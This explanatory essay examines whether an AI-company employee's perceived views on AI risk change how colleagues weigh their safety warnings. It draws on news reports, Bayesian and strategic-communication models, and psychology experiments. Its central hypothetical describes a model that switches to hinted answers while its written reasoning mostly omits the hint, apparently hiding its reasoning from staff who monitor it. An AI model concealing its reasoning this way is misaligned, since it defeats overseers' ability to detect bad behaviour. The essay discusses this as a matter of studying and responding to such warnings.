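# Whether a colleague's perceived views on AI risk change how their safety concerns are heard

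## Safety concerns and the camps people are sorted into

People who work at AI companies disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think advanced AI could kill everyone, some find that far-fetched, and colleagues usually know, or believe they know, who thinks what. The same people test new models and tell managers when a result worries them. A safety concern here is an employee's claim that a model, practice or decision could cause serious harm. The question is whether an employee's reputation on AI risk changes how others hear such a concern, and whether it should.

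In a hypothetical case, an engineer tests a model two weeks before its release. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the company's staff rely on that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The engineer gives the model 200 exam questions twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model switches to the hinted answer on 60 questions, but its written reasoning mentions the hint on only 9 of them. The engineer sends the transcripts to a manager, writing that the model seems to hide its reasoning and that the release should wait until someone understands why. Before opening the file, the manager remembers the engineer saying at lunch that there was a 30% chance of human extinction from AI. The manager's first thought is that this engineer would raise the same concern about any model.

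The manager could be right, but is relying on one remark at lunch instead of checking how often the engineer has raised an alarm before.

Researchers who study organisations call what the engineer did "employee voice", which means raising ideas or problems with people at work who could act on them. Campaigners often want public resignation letters too, but those are a different act with a different audience. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, urges staff to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks this works partly because the companies fear losing talent if their staff decide the companies are the bad guys.

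### Two camps, and the people who fit neither

A camp is a group of people whom others believe to share a general view of AI risk, whether or not they see themselves as a group. People are doom-leaning if others see them as giving substantial probability to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and skeptical if others see them as giving it little probability, often while taking present-day harms seriously. Surveys of AI researchers find groupings of opinion, so the camps have some basis, but a person's camp is a poor guide to what that person wants done about a particular model.

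Much of the sorting is based on p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The number is less exact than it sounds, because people define doom differently, estimate over different periods, and differ on whether to assume that somebody will build a superhuman AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic, gave no number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that any such probability is a gut guess. If 10% is enough to make a person doom-leaning, the label fits Amodei and many of the people who build Anthropic's models.

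Some people who think AI could cause human extinction still help build it. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies. She found that a belief in something like a 10% chance of everyone dying was not uncommon among them. Some told her that benefits such as an end to disease justified the gamble. Others thought that a rival would build the technology anyway, so they might as well be the ones to make it safer. A manager who hears that an engineer puts the risk at 30% therefore can't tell whether the engineer opposes releases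 in general, because the engineer may expect catastrophe from some later system and be content to ship the current one.

The camps also fit some sceptics poorly. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Gary Marcus (2026) leaves open whether current models are "smart" at all, but warns that nobody can control them once companies connect them to the internet. He is alarmed by their lack of common sense, which is nearly the opposite of fearing superintelligence. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI fairness and accountability nonprofit, objects to the sorting itself. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, she argues that funding for opposed camps has polarised the field and weakened policy just when the technology's effects on civil rights need attention. The same article quotes Hank Green, a science broadcaster who made a paid video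 with a group that warns of extinction. He leans towards thinking the idea of extinction by AI is silly, but still takes it seriously.

There are also more than two camps. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* adds accelerationists, who fear that regulation will stifle AI, and the researchers and advocates associated with the label "AI ethics". Sun adds a group she calls AI populists, made up of union advocates, social conservatives and environmentalists who see AI mainly as another way for a few rich companies to gain power. People in the doom-leaning camp also disagree with each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many safety advocates risk being too cosy with the AI companies.

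The essay *some reasons to not say doomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label itself does some damage because it turns a belief based on the evidence so far into a lasting trait of the person. At lunch, the engineer gave an estimate that new arguments could change. The manager remembers it as a trait, and then sees the test result as another sign of that trait.

### Four reasons to give a concern less weight

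The manager could have any of four reasons for taking the message lightly, and in a real meeting they run together.

The manager might discount the engineer's message for several reasons. The content may be weak, since the engineer used one exam and one kind of hint and ran the test only once. That objection applies no matter who sends the message. The engineer may lack expertise, having joined the evaluation team last month without learning how patchy the model's written reasoning normally is. The engineer may also benefit from a delay, for example if their own project would get more computing time. Or the manager may know only that the engineer is doom-leaning and discount the message for that reason.

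A discount is how much less weight a listener gives a concern because of who raised it, with the content held fixed. Suppose the manager puts the chance of a real problem at 25% when this engineer sends the file, but would put it at 40% if the same file came from a colleague whose views on extinction nobody knew. If the two colleagues are equally skilled and impartial, the 15-point difference is a discount for the engineer's perceived camp. Weak content doesn't produce a discount, because it lowers both estimates equally. A skeptic's concerns can also be discounted, as when a doom-leaning manager dismisses a report of biased outputs because its author "only cares about small stuff".

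This section is about concerns being judged by the speaker's perceived camp, which people arguing in public constantly mix with the speaker's stake in the outcome. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the two companies were gambling with everyone's lives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on technology, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When Amodei then called for slower development, Sacks posted that the companies should stop pretending their motive was purely altruistic (The Tribune, *If they can't do it, step aside*). He told CBS News that political actors had an incentive to amplify fear before an election (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

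These claims about what somebody stands to gain could be true, and an investigator could look for proof by finding out who knew of the resignation beforehand and who profits from a slowdown. But they are not evidence about whether the models can be controlled. Sacks addressed that question separately, saying that the risks were manageable and that he would support a company that slowed down out of fear of its unreleased models.

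It is sometimes fair to give people's views less weight because they have a financial stake. Sun told 80,000 Hours that people who do policy advocacy while on an AI company's payroll look like shills, and that the public is right to see them that way. But a stake does not always count against a warning. Sun also described people joining the AI companies to get equity because they expect those without it to have no economic leverage later. An engineer who owns shares and asks for a delay is arguing against their own financial interest, at least in the short run, so a manager who considered only stake would have some reason to take the warning more seriously.

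### Testimony and evidence the listener can check

When someone says "I think this is dangerous," listeners have to decide whether to take their word for it, but listeners can check the transcripts themselves. Another engineer can rerun the 200 questions in an afternoon, and if the counts are again 60 and 9, nobody's opinion about extinction affects that result.

Most real concerns contain some of each. Even with the file open, the manager depends on the engineer for things it does not contain, such as whether the engineer ran ten other tests that found nothing. The step from "the reasoning leaves out the hint" to "the model hides its reasoning" is also a judgment, since a written explanation can be incomplete for more ordinary reasons than concealment. A person who expects AI to deceive its makers may take that step sooner than others would. Some attention to the speaker's general views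 is therefore reasonable here, and the manager can address both problems with little effort by asking for the other tests and having a colleague with different views read the transcripts.

Checking takes time, and the manager decides whether to spend it before knowing what a check would find. Doubts that should apply only to the engineer's interpretation can then keep anyone from looking at the data.

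Coxon's warning was almost entirely testimony. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private. Outsiders cannot check those private conversations. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that three safety researchers at Anthropic, including Hubinger, publicly backed him, and that one called his account "broadly accurate". Their agreement adds some weight because they still work at the company they were describing, but it is also testimony, and a skeptic would place them in the same camp as Coxon.

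Audience size also doesn't help a listener judge whether a warning is true. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea that a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep running into it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one.

### How "doomer" became an insult

People use "doomer" for anyone who thinks AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to make sacrifices to prevent it, and also for the smaller group who think it is likely. In other debates, such as the one over climate change, the word often means a fatalist who thinks action is pointless. Few people worried about AI hold that view, but the word still carries that connotation.

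Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, summarises her as calling "doomer" the "lowest-status label" in Silicon Valley. Sun's explanation is that the region's many factions share one firm belief, that technological progress is good, and that accelerationists have used the word to mark people as enemies of progress. In this picture, a doomer is a pessimist with little drive who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution.

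Sun placed this attitude mostly among start-ups and venture capitalists and thought it "less true at the AI labs", where many people hold the views in question. She said technical safety work is still respected, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have raised the alarm themselves. When Qureshi asked what the stigma does inside the labs, Sun talked mainly about career choices, saying that impressionable young people avoid safety work because it looks timid. She did not describe a manager ignoring a warning. Her evidence is a reporter's impression from many conversations, without counts, so it is better evidence that the stigma exists than of how strong it is in any one company.

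In Washington, "doomer" became a term of political attack. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim that a billion-dollar plot lay behind public hostility to AI. Sun said that Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen had tied AI safety to "woke" regulation in the minds of the American right. By April 2026, the Inquirer reported, political fundraising groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology were calling the safety community "doomers" and accusing it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Lehane's use of the word matters most for the engineer's case because he is an executive at an AI company.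 He was talking about an act of violence, not a colleague's test result, but staff who share the views he had in mind could reasonably wonder whether the word covers them.

Political views on AI risk have shifted in different directions. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials who had all but sneered at AI safety in 2025 and were reconsidering after a new model appeared. But in September 2026, in the week after Coxon resigned, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and listed them with the Russia investigation and his impeachments (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had just called the risk "scary as hell". How alarmist an employee's warning sounds therefore varies from month to month and from one politician to another.

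### What is known from inside the companies

Many employees of AI companies are open about their worries. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Signing with a thousand others is much safer than sending a lone message that holds up a release, so the letter is weak evidence of what the engineer would face.

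By November the disagreements had reached the press. Wright's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* drew on an Axios investigation with more than two dozen anonymous sources and described staff who suspected that their leaders cared too much about winning the race to care about safety. Some researchers wanted all training of new models to stop, while others were confident that people would always be able to control them. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* summarised the same investigation as a conflict between worried workers and managers intent on keeping their companies' place in the race. Competition alone would be enough to explain why a warning fails, whatever anyone thought of the person who gave it. A manager under pressure to ship might resist the engineer's message just as hard if the company's best-known skeptic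 had sent it.

No known study has directly tested whether a colleague's perceived camp changes how their safety concerns are heard inside an AI company. A news search on stigma in the labs found only journalism, but it did not cover research databases, so a little-noticed paper may exist. A direct test would give managers the same concern under the names of colleagues with different reputations and compare what the managers did next. Without such a test, the evidence has to come from formal models, experiments in other settings, surveys of AI researchers and case reports, especially those about the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024.

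## Formal models of believing and giving a warning

Economists and political scientists have built models of how far a listener should trust an adviser and when an adviser will tell the truth. The models show what follows if people reason consistently and certain assumptions hold. That is enough to tell when a listener is right to give a warning less weight, but not what managers at AI companies actually do. The percentages in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates of real behavior.

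### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hazard, and two colleagues examine it separately. The doom-leaning colleague warns 90% of the time when there is a hazard and 60% of the time when there is none. The skeptical colleague warns 50% of the time when there is a hazard and 5% of the time when there is none. The second figure for each colleague is their false-alarm rate.

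Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the hazard and 900 would not. The doom-leaning colleague would warn about 90 of the hazardous models and 540 of the harmless ones, so about 14% of those 630 warnings would be right. The skeptical colleague would warn about 50 hazardous models and 45 harmless ones, so about 53% of those 95 warnings would be right. A warning should therefore raise the manager's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 10% to 14% if it comes from the doom-leaning colleague, and to 53% if it comes from the skeptical one.

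Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the same answers through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a warning if the hazard is real divided by the probability of a warning if it is not. The ratio is 1.5 for the doom-leaning colleague (90% divided by 60%) and 10 for the skeptical one (50% divided by 5%). The manager multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, which become 1.5 to 9 after the doom-leaning colleague's warning and 10 to 9 after the skeptical colleague's.

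A colleague's silence is also evidence. The doom-leaning colleague would stay silent about 10 hazardous models and 360 harmless ones, so their silence should lower the manager's estimate of the chance that a model is hazardous to 2.7%. The skeptical colleague would stay silent about 50 hazardous models and 855 harmless ones, so their silence should lower it only to 5.5%. A manager who stops consulting the doom-leaning colleague because "they always warn" therefore loses the stronger evidence of safety that this colleague's silence would provide.

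This calculation does not include the colleague's p(doom), which matters only if it changes how often the colleague warns about this kind of hazard. It might, because a person who thinks hazards are common needs less evidence to believe in one, and so catches more real hazards and raises more false alarms. But an engineer who expects catastrophe from some future superintelligence can still read 200 exam transcripts as carefully as anyone else.

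A manager who guesses a colleague's false-alarm rate from the colleague's views on AI risk can easily get it wrong. Suppose the manager assumes a rate of 60% for a doom-leaning colleague whose true rate is 20%. The correct likelihood ratio is then 4.5, and a warning should raise the manager's probability that the problem is real to 33% instead of 14%.

| Colleague | Warns if hazard is real | Warns if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of hazard after a warning | Chance of hazard after silence |
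|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom-leaning, as the manager imagines | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Doom-leaning, true rate | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Skeptical | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% | 5.5% |

If the manager delays a release whenever the chance of a hazard is above 30%, the mistake changes the decision. Over 1,000 models, the manager would ship 90 hazardous ones that the colleague had correctly warned about. Listening would have meant delaying 270 models, 180 of them needlessly, but the manager's own standard justifies this because a third of the delayed models would have been hazardous. A manager who makes the opposite mistake, assuming a rate of 20% when the true rate is 60%, will delay hundreds of harmless models.

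The manager could correct either mistake by recording past warnings and how they turned out, but a warning that nobody investigates is often remembered as another false alarm.

The discount for over-warning also has a limit. A person who warns about everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their warning should leave the listener's belief unchanged. A warning should make the listener feel safer only if they believe the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no hazard than when there is one. A manager who knows only that an engineer is quick to worry has no such reason to become more confident in the release. A similar reversal may happen in politics. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) examines cases where negative information about a candidate strengthens a voter's good opinion, and models how this could happen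 without irrational thinking.

### Shared arguments and evidence the manager can check

Suppose five doom-leaning colleagues warn the manager, and each one's actual chance of warning is 90% when there is a hazard and 20% when there isn't. If they reached their views independently, the manager should multiply the odds of a hazard by 4.5 for each warning, which raises its probability from 10% to more than 99%.

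But all five may have read the same internal memo, whose argument would convince either all of them or none. Then the first warning raises the manager's estimate to 33% and the other four add nothing, because once one of them had warned, the rest would have done so whether or not the hazard was real. Most groups fall between these extremes, with some shared reading and some separate observation, so the manager should ask what each person saw for themselves.

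Two warnings can be independent even when they come from people in the same camp. Two doom-leaning engineers who ran different tests have two pieces of evidence, while a doom-leaning engineer and a skeptic who both relied on the same faulty spreadsheet have only one. Likewise, the three Anthropic researchers who backed Jacob Coxon's account of private conversations at the company add more support to it if they heard such conversations themselves than if his post reminded them of arguments they already accepted.

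The source of a warning matters less when the manager can check the evidence. Suppose the engineer found that the model follows hints but leaves them out of its written reasoning, a pattern that occurs in 80% of models with the hazard and 10% of models without it. A manager who reruns the test and sees the pattern should raise their estimated probability of the hazard from 10% to 47%, no matter who sent the file. The engineer's alarm adds no evidence unless it is based on something besides that result.

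The sender still matters if they chose which results to send. If the engineer ran ten separate tests of this quality and passed on only one that looked bad, the manager has learned much less, because a harmless model would fail at least one of the ten about 65% of the time. The manager's estimate should then be about 15%, not 47%. Rerunning the failed test on fresh questions will probably reveal a fluke, but a harmless quirk of the model would produce the same result again, so the manager would also need to see the other nine results.

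### Advisers who want a stronger response

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of communication into two approaches, based on whether the listener can check the speaker's claims. In models of "verifiable disclosure", people can withhold information but cannot lie. The other approach began with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) and covers communication that economists call cheap talk, because speakers face no direct penalty for saying something false.

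In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender knows the value of some quantity and a receiver acts on what the sender reports. The action affects both of them, but they want slightly different actions. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the value falls in, rather than its exact value.

Suppose an engineer knows how serious a problem is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The manager wants a response that matches the severity, while the engineer wants one 10 points stronger, and each dislikes large misses much more than small ones. If the manager believed the engineer's exact figures, the engineer would report 50 for a problem of severity 40. The manager would learn to subtract 10, the engineer would then add 20, and so on, so the manager could not infer the severity from an exact figure.

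The engineer can credibly convey only whether the problem's severity is above or below 30. The manager responds to "minor" with 15 and to "serious" with 65, the middle of each range. An engineer who sees a problem of severity 25 wants a response of 35. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so the engineer has no reason to exaggerate. But the engineer sends the same message for a problem of severity 31 as for one of severity 95.

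If the engineer wanted a response only 2 points stronger than the manager did, the messages could distinguish five levels of severity. At 25 points or more, the engineer's messages would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that communication can be more informative when the two people's preferences are more alike. They also showed that, under further assumptions, both people would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they had to choose before the sender saw the evidence. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

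The manager in this model knows how far the engineer's wishes differ, corrects for this, and on average responds at the right level. But both of them lose detail about the problem. A doom-leaning engineer who wants a much stronger response to every problem may find it hard to convey that a new one is far worse than the last.

The assumptions are demanding because the receiver must know how far and in which direction the sender's preferences differ from their own, must be unable to check the claim, and must deal with the sender only once. A manager at an AI company may misjudge the difference, since the engineer may want exactly the response that the manager would want after seeing the same evidence.

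### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

Bias can also make advice more useful. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, asked how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, follows him in arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Psychologists have tested whether listeners give extra credit to people who argue against their expected side.

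The manager who delays only above 30% illustrates Calvert's point. Suppose a neutral colleague warns 75% of the time when a hazard is real and 25% of the time when it is not. Their warning raises the manager's estimate of the risk from 10% to 25%, which is still too low to delay the release, so consulting them never changes the decision. The skeptic's warning raises the estimate to 53%, which is enough for a delay. This manager therefore gets more use from the skeptic, even though the skeptic misses half of all hazards and the neutral colleague misses only a quarter.

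The reverse is true for a very cautious manager who ships only if the chance of a hazard is below 3%. An all-clear from the neutral colleague lowers the chance to 3.6%, and one from the skeptic lowers it to 5.5%, so the manager does not ship the model in either case. An all-clear from the doom-leaning colleague with the 60% false-alarm rate lowers it to 2.7%, so the manager ships.

Calvert showed that, in some reasonable circumstances, a rational decision maker should seek out sources that share their leaning, even when those sources are no easier to consult. A manager who is inclined to ship may therefore consult a skeptic rather than a doom-leaning engineer without being prejudiced against the engineer. But this reasoning depends on how accurate the manager's beliefs are about how often each of them warns.

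The worked example also assumes that advisers don't change their advice to suit how the manager will use it. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model but makes the adviser strategic. A policy maker decides whether to undertake a project, and an adviser who knows its merit recommends for or against it. The adviser's leaning is common knowledge.

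In one illustration of the formula, a project's merit is equally likely to be anything from -10 to 10, and the policy maker goes ahead if merit plus a personal leaning of 2 is positive. An adviser with a leaning of -7 opposes every project with a merit below 7. Because that adviser objects so often, the policy maker still expects a small gain after hearing a "no" and ignores it. An adviser with a leaning of -5 also opposes most projects, but a "no" from that adviser is just informative enough to stop a project.

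At the other extreme, an adviser with a leaning of 8 says no only when merit is below -8. The policy maker can rely completely on that rare objection, but gets no warning about projects between -8 and -2, which the policy maker would also want to avoid. The best adviser in this model has a leaning of 2, the same as the policy maker's. An enthusiast's warning is very informative, but a company that relied on enthusiasts for warnings would miss many problems.

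Letterie and Swank reach a different answer when the policy maker must also persuade someone else, such as a doubtful parliament. The policy maker may then prefer an adviser whose leaning is closer to parliament's, even though that adviser is less useful for the policy maker's own decision. By the same logic, a manager who wants to convince a cautious board that a release is safe could gain from asking a doom-leaning engineer to review it.

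If the manager can ask two people, their biases should point in opposite directions. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers a decision maker advised by two perfectly informed experts, neither of whom wants quite what the decision maker wants. Consulting both always helps when their biases are opposed and never helps when they are biased the same way, though a pair of extremists is of no value. This supports having a colleague with different views read the engineer's transcripts, provided both the colleague and the engineer would change their minds if the transcripts were clear enough.

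A leader can sometimes do better with fewer advisers. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) compares a loyal adviser, who shares the leader's aims but knows less or knows much the same things as others, with a better-informed but more biased one. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may first have to drop the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful.

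All these results assume that listeners adjust for bias by the right amount. Chung and Harbaugh tested a related model in an experiment and found that decision makers partly discounted a recommendation when they knew the expert was biased towards it.

### Why an honest employee may stay silent

During the Cold War, an American foreign policy analyst might have favoured better relations with Cuba but kept quiet for fear of seeming soft on communism. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, uses this case to introduce a model of honest advisers who hide what they know. The model fits the fear of seeming alarmist about AI just as well. In it, even an adviser who is neither vain nor timid may stay quiet, wanting only to be believed next time.

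Suppose that 30% of advisers are biased and always warn. The other 70% are honest and warn only when they see danger, which is 20% of the time. Out of 100 advisers, 30 biased ones and 14 honest ones will warn, so 68% of those who warn (30 of 44) are biased. An honest adviser who reports a real danger therefore raises the manager's suspicion of bias from 30% to 68%. Staying silent would have lowered it to zero, because only honest advisers are ever silent.

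Later events may reduce the suspicion that the engineer is biased, but not eliminate it. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that honest advisers warn about 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. If the danger proves real, the suspicion falls to 35%, which is still above the original 30% because biased advisers warn about every dangerous model and honest ones miss some. If the model proves safe, the suspicion rises to 90%. If the company fixes the problem before release, people may never learn whether the engineer was right, and the suspicion then stays at 68%.

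Whether the engineer speaks depends on how much the engineer values future trust. Suppose a better decision today is worth 10 points to the engineer and complete trust in later discussions is worth 20, with partial trust worth a proportional share. Speaking reduces trust to 32%, whereas silence would raise it to 100%, so the engineer loses 68% of 20, or 13.6 points, by speaking. This is more than the 10 points from a better decision, so the engineer stays silent.

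The same engineer speaks if the truth is sure to come out. After seeing signs of danger, the engineer is 80% sure the danger is real, and expects a suspicion of 35% if it is and 90% if it isn't. The average is about 46%, so the engineer expects to lose 9.2 points by speaking, slightly less than the 10 points gained.

The manager loses information when honest advisers stay silent. When they speak freely, a warning raises the manager's estimate of the risk from 20% to 39%, and silence lowers it to 5%. If all the honest advisers hold back, only biased ones warn, and the estimate stays at 20% whether or not the manager hears a warning.

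This silence can lead to more silence. If honest advisers report only half of the dangers they see, 81% of the people who warn are biased, so the honest advisers who still warn suffer more for it. Their warnings also achieve less, because the manager is right to believe each one less.

Morris's own model has two periods and lets the biased adviser hold back too. In each period the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the adviser receives a signal that is right more than half of the time but not always. An honest adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants the decision maker to lean further towards 1. After the first decision, everyone learns the truth and the decision maker revises her opinion of the adviser, who then advises her on a new question.

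In the second period the adviser no longer has a reputation to protect, so an honest adviser tells the truth and a biased one says 1 regardless. How much the decision maker's belief changes depends on how much she trusts the adviser. If signals are right three-quarters of the time, hearing 1 from an adviser she trusts completely raises her belief that the state is 1 from 50% to 75%. If she thinks the adviser is 70% likely to be honest, her belief rises only to 63%, and if she is sure the adviser is biased, it stays at 50%. So an honest adviser who cares only about good decisions still has a reason to protect their reputation in the first period.

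Morris proves that whenever first-period advice carries any information, saying 1 lowers the adviser's reputation and saying 0 raises it, even if 1 turns out to be true. He also proves that first-period advice carries no information if the later decision matters enough compared with the current one. The honest adviser says 0 more often to avoid looking biased, which makes saying 1 stronger evidence of bias and less persuasive. The biased adviser then also has less reason to say 1. Eventually the decision maker learns nothing from their messages about the world or about the adviser.

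This complete breakdown is certain only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones, so Morris concludes that concern for reputation does its harm where the harm matters least. That conclusion is reassuring only if everyone agrees on which decisions matter. An engineer who expects the real danger to come from a later system has a strong reason to save credibility for it, and may keep quiet now about a problem that the manager would want to know about.

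Morris contrasts his model with earlier work by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in which managers say what is expected because they want to look smart. An engineer may fear looking biased as well as looking incompetent. Being proved right is good evidence of competence, but in Morris's model even a correct warning leaves the adviser under more suspicion of bias than before.

### Where Morris's model fits an AI company and where it does not

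The biased adviser in Morris's model need not be dishonest or self-interested. Morris points out in an appendix that the adviser could want exactly what the decision maker wants but be certain from the outset that the answer is 1. A doom-leaning colleague who was sure that every new model was dangerous would fit this description. But a colleague could put the chance of extinction over some longer period at 30% without being sure that every new model is dangerous.

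The model also assumes that everyone suspects a bias in the same direction. But AI companies have both skeptics and doom-leaning staff, so a manager may suspect an engineer of playing down a problem as easily as exaggerating it. Morris notes that if the two suspicions are equally strong and the adviser has only two possible messages, honest advisers can always tell the truth. With more than two possible messages, reports would tend to cluster in the middle. Engineers who feared both suspicions might call nearly every problem a moderate risk, and the manager would then have trouble identifying the severe ones.

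Morris also assumes that the decision maker cannot promise to reward advice that proves accurate, and that the honest adviser gets no satisfaction from telling the truth for its own sake. He says that an adviser who valued honesty in itself would be more likely to be distinguishable from the biased ones. Many engineers probably do value it, so the model may overestimate how often they would keep quiet. Surveys and interviews can measure how often people at work hold back.

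In Morris's model, judging advisers has two benefits: biased advisers moderate their advice to protect their reputations, and managers learn whom to trust later. But managers lose information when honest advisers hide what they know. Any of these three effects can be the largest, so the model does not imply that managers should stop judging their advisers. Working together for longer does not guarantee that honest advisers will share what they know. In a version of the model that repeats forever, even an extremely patient honest adviser may be unable to communicate.

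### Withholding evidence that anyone could check

Morris's model applies to judgments that the adviser cannot prove. He notes that concern for reputation could keep advisers truthful if they could later prove what they had seen. The engineer with the transcripts would therefore seem to have nothing to fear, because the manager can rerun the test.

*Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) models an adviser who may come across a fact and can withhold it but cannot invent it. Biased and honest advisers care equally about seeming unbiased, but one kind may be more likely to find the fact. If biased advisers are more likely to find it, revealing it makes the adviser look biased even though the fact is true. When reputation matters enough, both kinds can end up hiding it. In one example, nobody reveals the fact, even though both kinds of adviser and the decision maker would choose the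 same action if it came out.

The engineer's test could be a case of this. Suppose again that 30% of staff are biased. Suppose also that when a model hides its reasoning, biased staff discover this 60% of the time, because they look for it, and honest staff discover it 20% of the time. Then 56% of the people who could send such transcripts are biased. The manager can confirm every count in the file and still reasonably think, "only a doomer would have run this test." That thought should not affect how the manager interprets the counts, but an engineer who expects it may never send them.

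It therefore matters who runs the tests. Orzach shows that if honest staff are at least as likely as biased staff to find such a result, there is an equilibrium in which honest staff always report it. A company could move towards this by making the test a routine duty for the whole evaluation team, so that colleagues could infer little about a person's views from the fact that they found a problem.

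Orzach's other remedy is for advisers to promise, before they know the results, that they will report them, as some economists do when they register a plan for analysing an experiment. If advisers care enough about their reputations, biased and honest ones can both promise to reveal everything, because refusing would look biased. He adds that researchers can rarely bind themselves to such a promise alone, so a third party with access to the data may have to enforce it. In the engineer's case, the company could decide before the test to send the full counts to the manager and a second reviewer, whatever they turn out to be.

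## Experiments on how a speaker's side changes a listener's judgment

In most of the formal models, listeners correct for a speaker's leaning by the right amount. Psychologists have tested what people actually do when they learn which side a speaker is on. Most of their participants were students or members of the public judging strangers, and none had to decide whether to release an AI model. So the experiments can show which mistakes people tend to make, but not how large those mistakes are among managers at AI companies.

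### Judging expertise by agreement

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked 1,500 American adults to judge unfamiliar scientists who had written about climate change, the disposal of nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. Participants imagined that a friend was thinking of reading a scientist's book, and they saw his photograph, his credentials and a passage from the book. Each scientist had a doctorate from one leading university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. For each scientist, only the passage varied between participants. Some read that he considered the risk serious and well established, others that he considered it small or unproven. They then said how far they agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

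The researchers had also measured participants' worldviews. "Hierarchical individualists" respect traditional authority and dislike regulation of business, while "egalitarian communitarians" care more about equality and collective responsibility. When the scientist called climate change an established risk, the individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than the egalitarians to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely to accept him. The gaps were around 60 points for handguns and between 20 and 30 for nuclear waste. These estimates are for people with fairly pronounced worldviews, so readers nearer the middle would have differed less.

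Some of this is reasonable, because someone with good grounds to believe the climate is warming has some reason to doubt a scientist who denies it. But people who count only those who agree with them as experts will always find that experts share their view. In another part of the study, the two groups disagreed about what most experts think. A manager who judges competence this way could conclude that everyone competent on the team was happy with the release.

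The habit seems to have limits. The theory behind the experiment also predicts that telling people about a scientific consensus will drive the groups further apart, but later studies on climate change have mostly not found this.

Kahan's participants rated a scientist on the same claim they disliked. The engineer's manager disliked a remark about human extinction and then received a file of exam transcripts. The remark can affect how the manager reads the file only if the manager's doubt about what the engineer says on extinction spreads to what the engineer says about the transcripts.

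### Political views and an unrelated task

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether doubt spreads in this way. American adults from an online work platform sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". In between, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would help interest young people in politics. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four helpers, each shown with an animal photograph instead of a name. They believed the helpers were earlier participants, but the helpers were computer programs.

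Two helpers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and the other two agreed on 20%. Within each pair, one helper sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other sorted 50% correctly, no better than guessing. No rule determined which shapes were blaps, so participants could not learn to sort them and did best by relying on an accurate helper.

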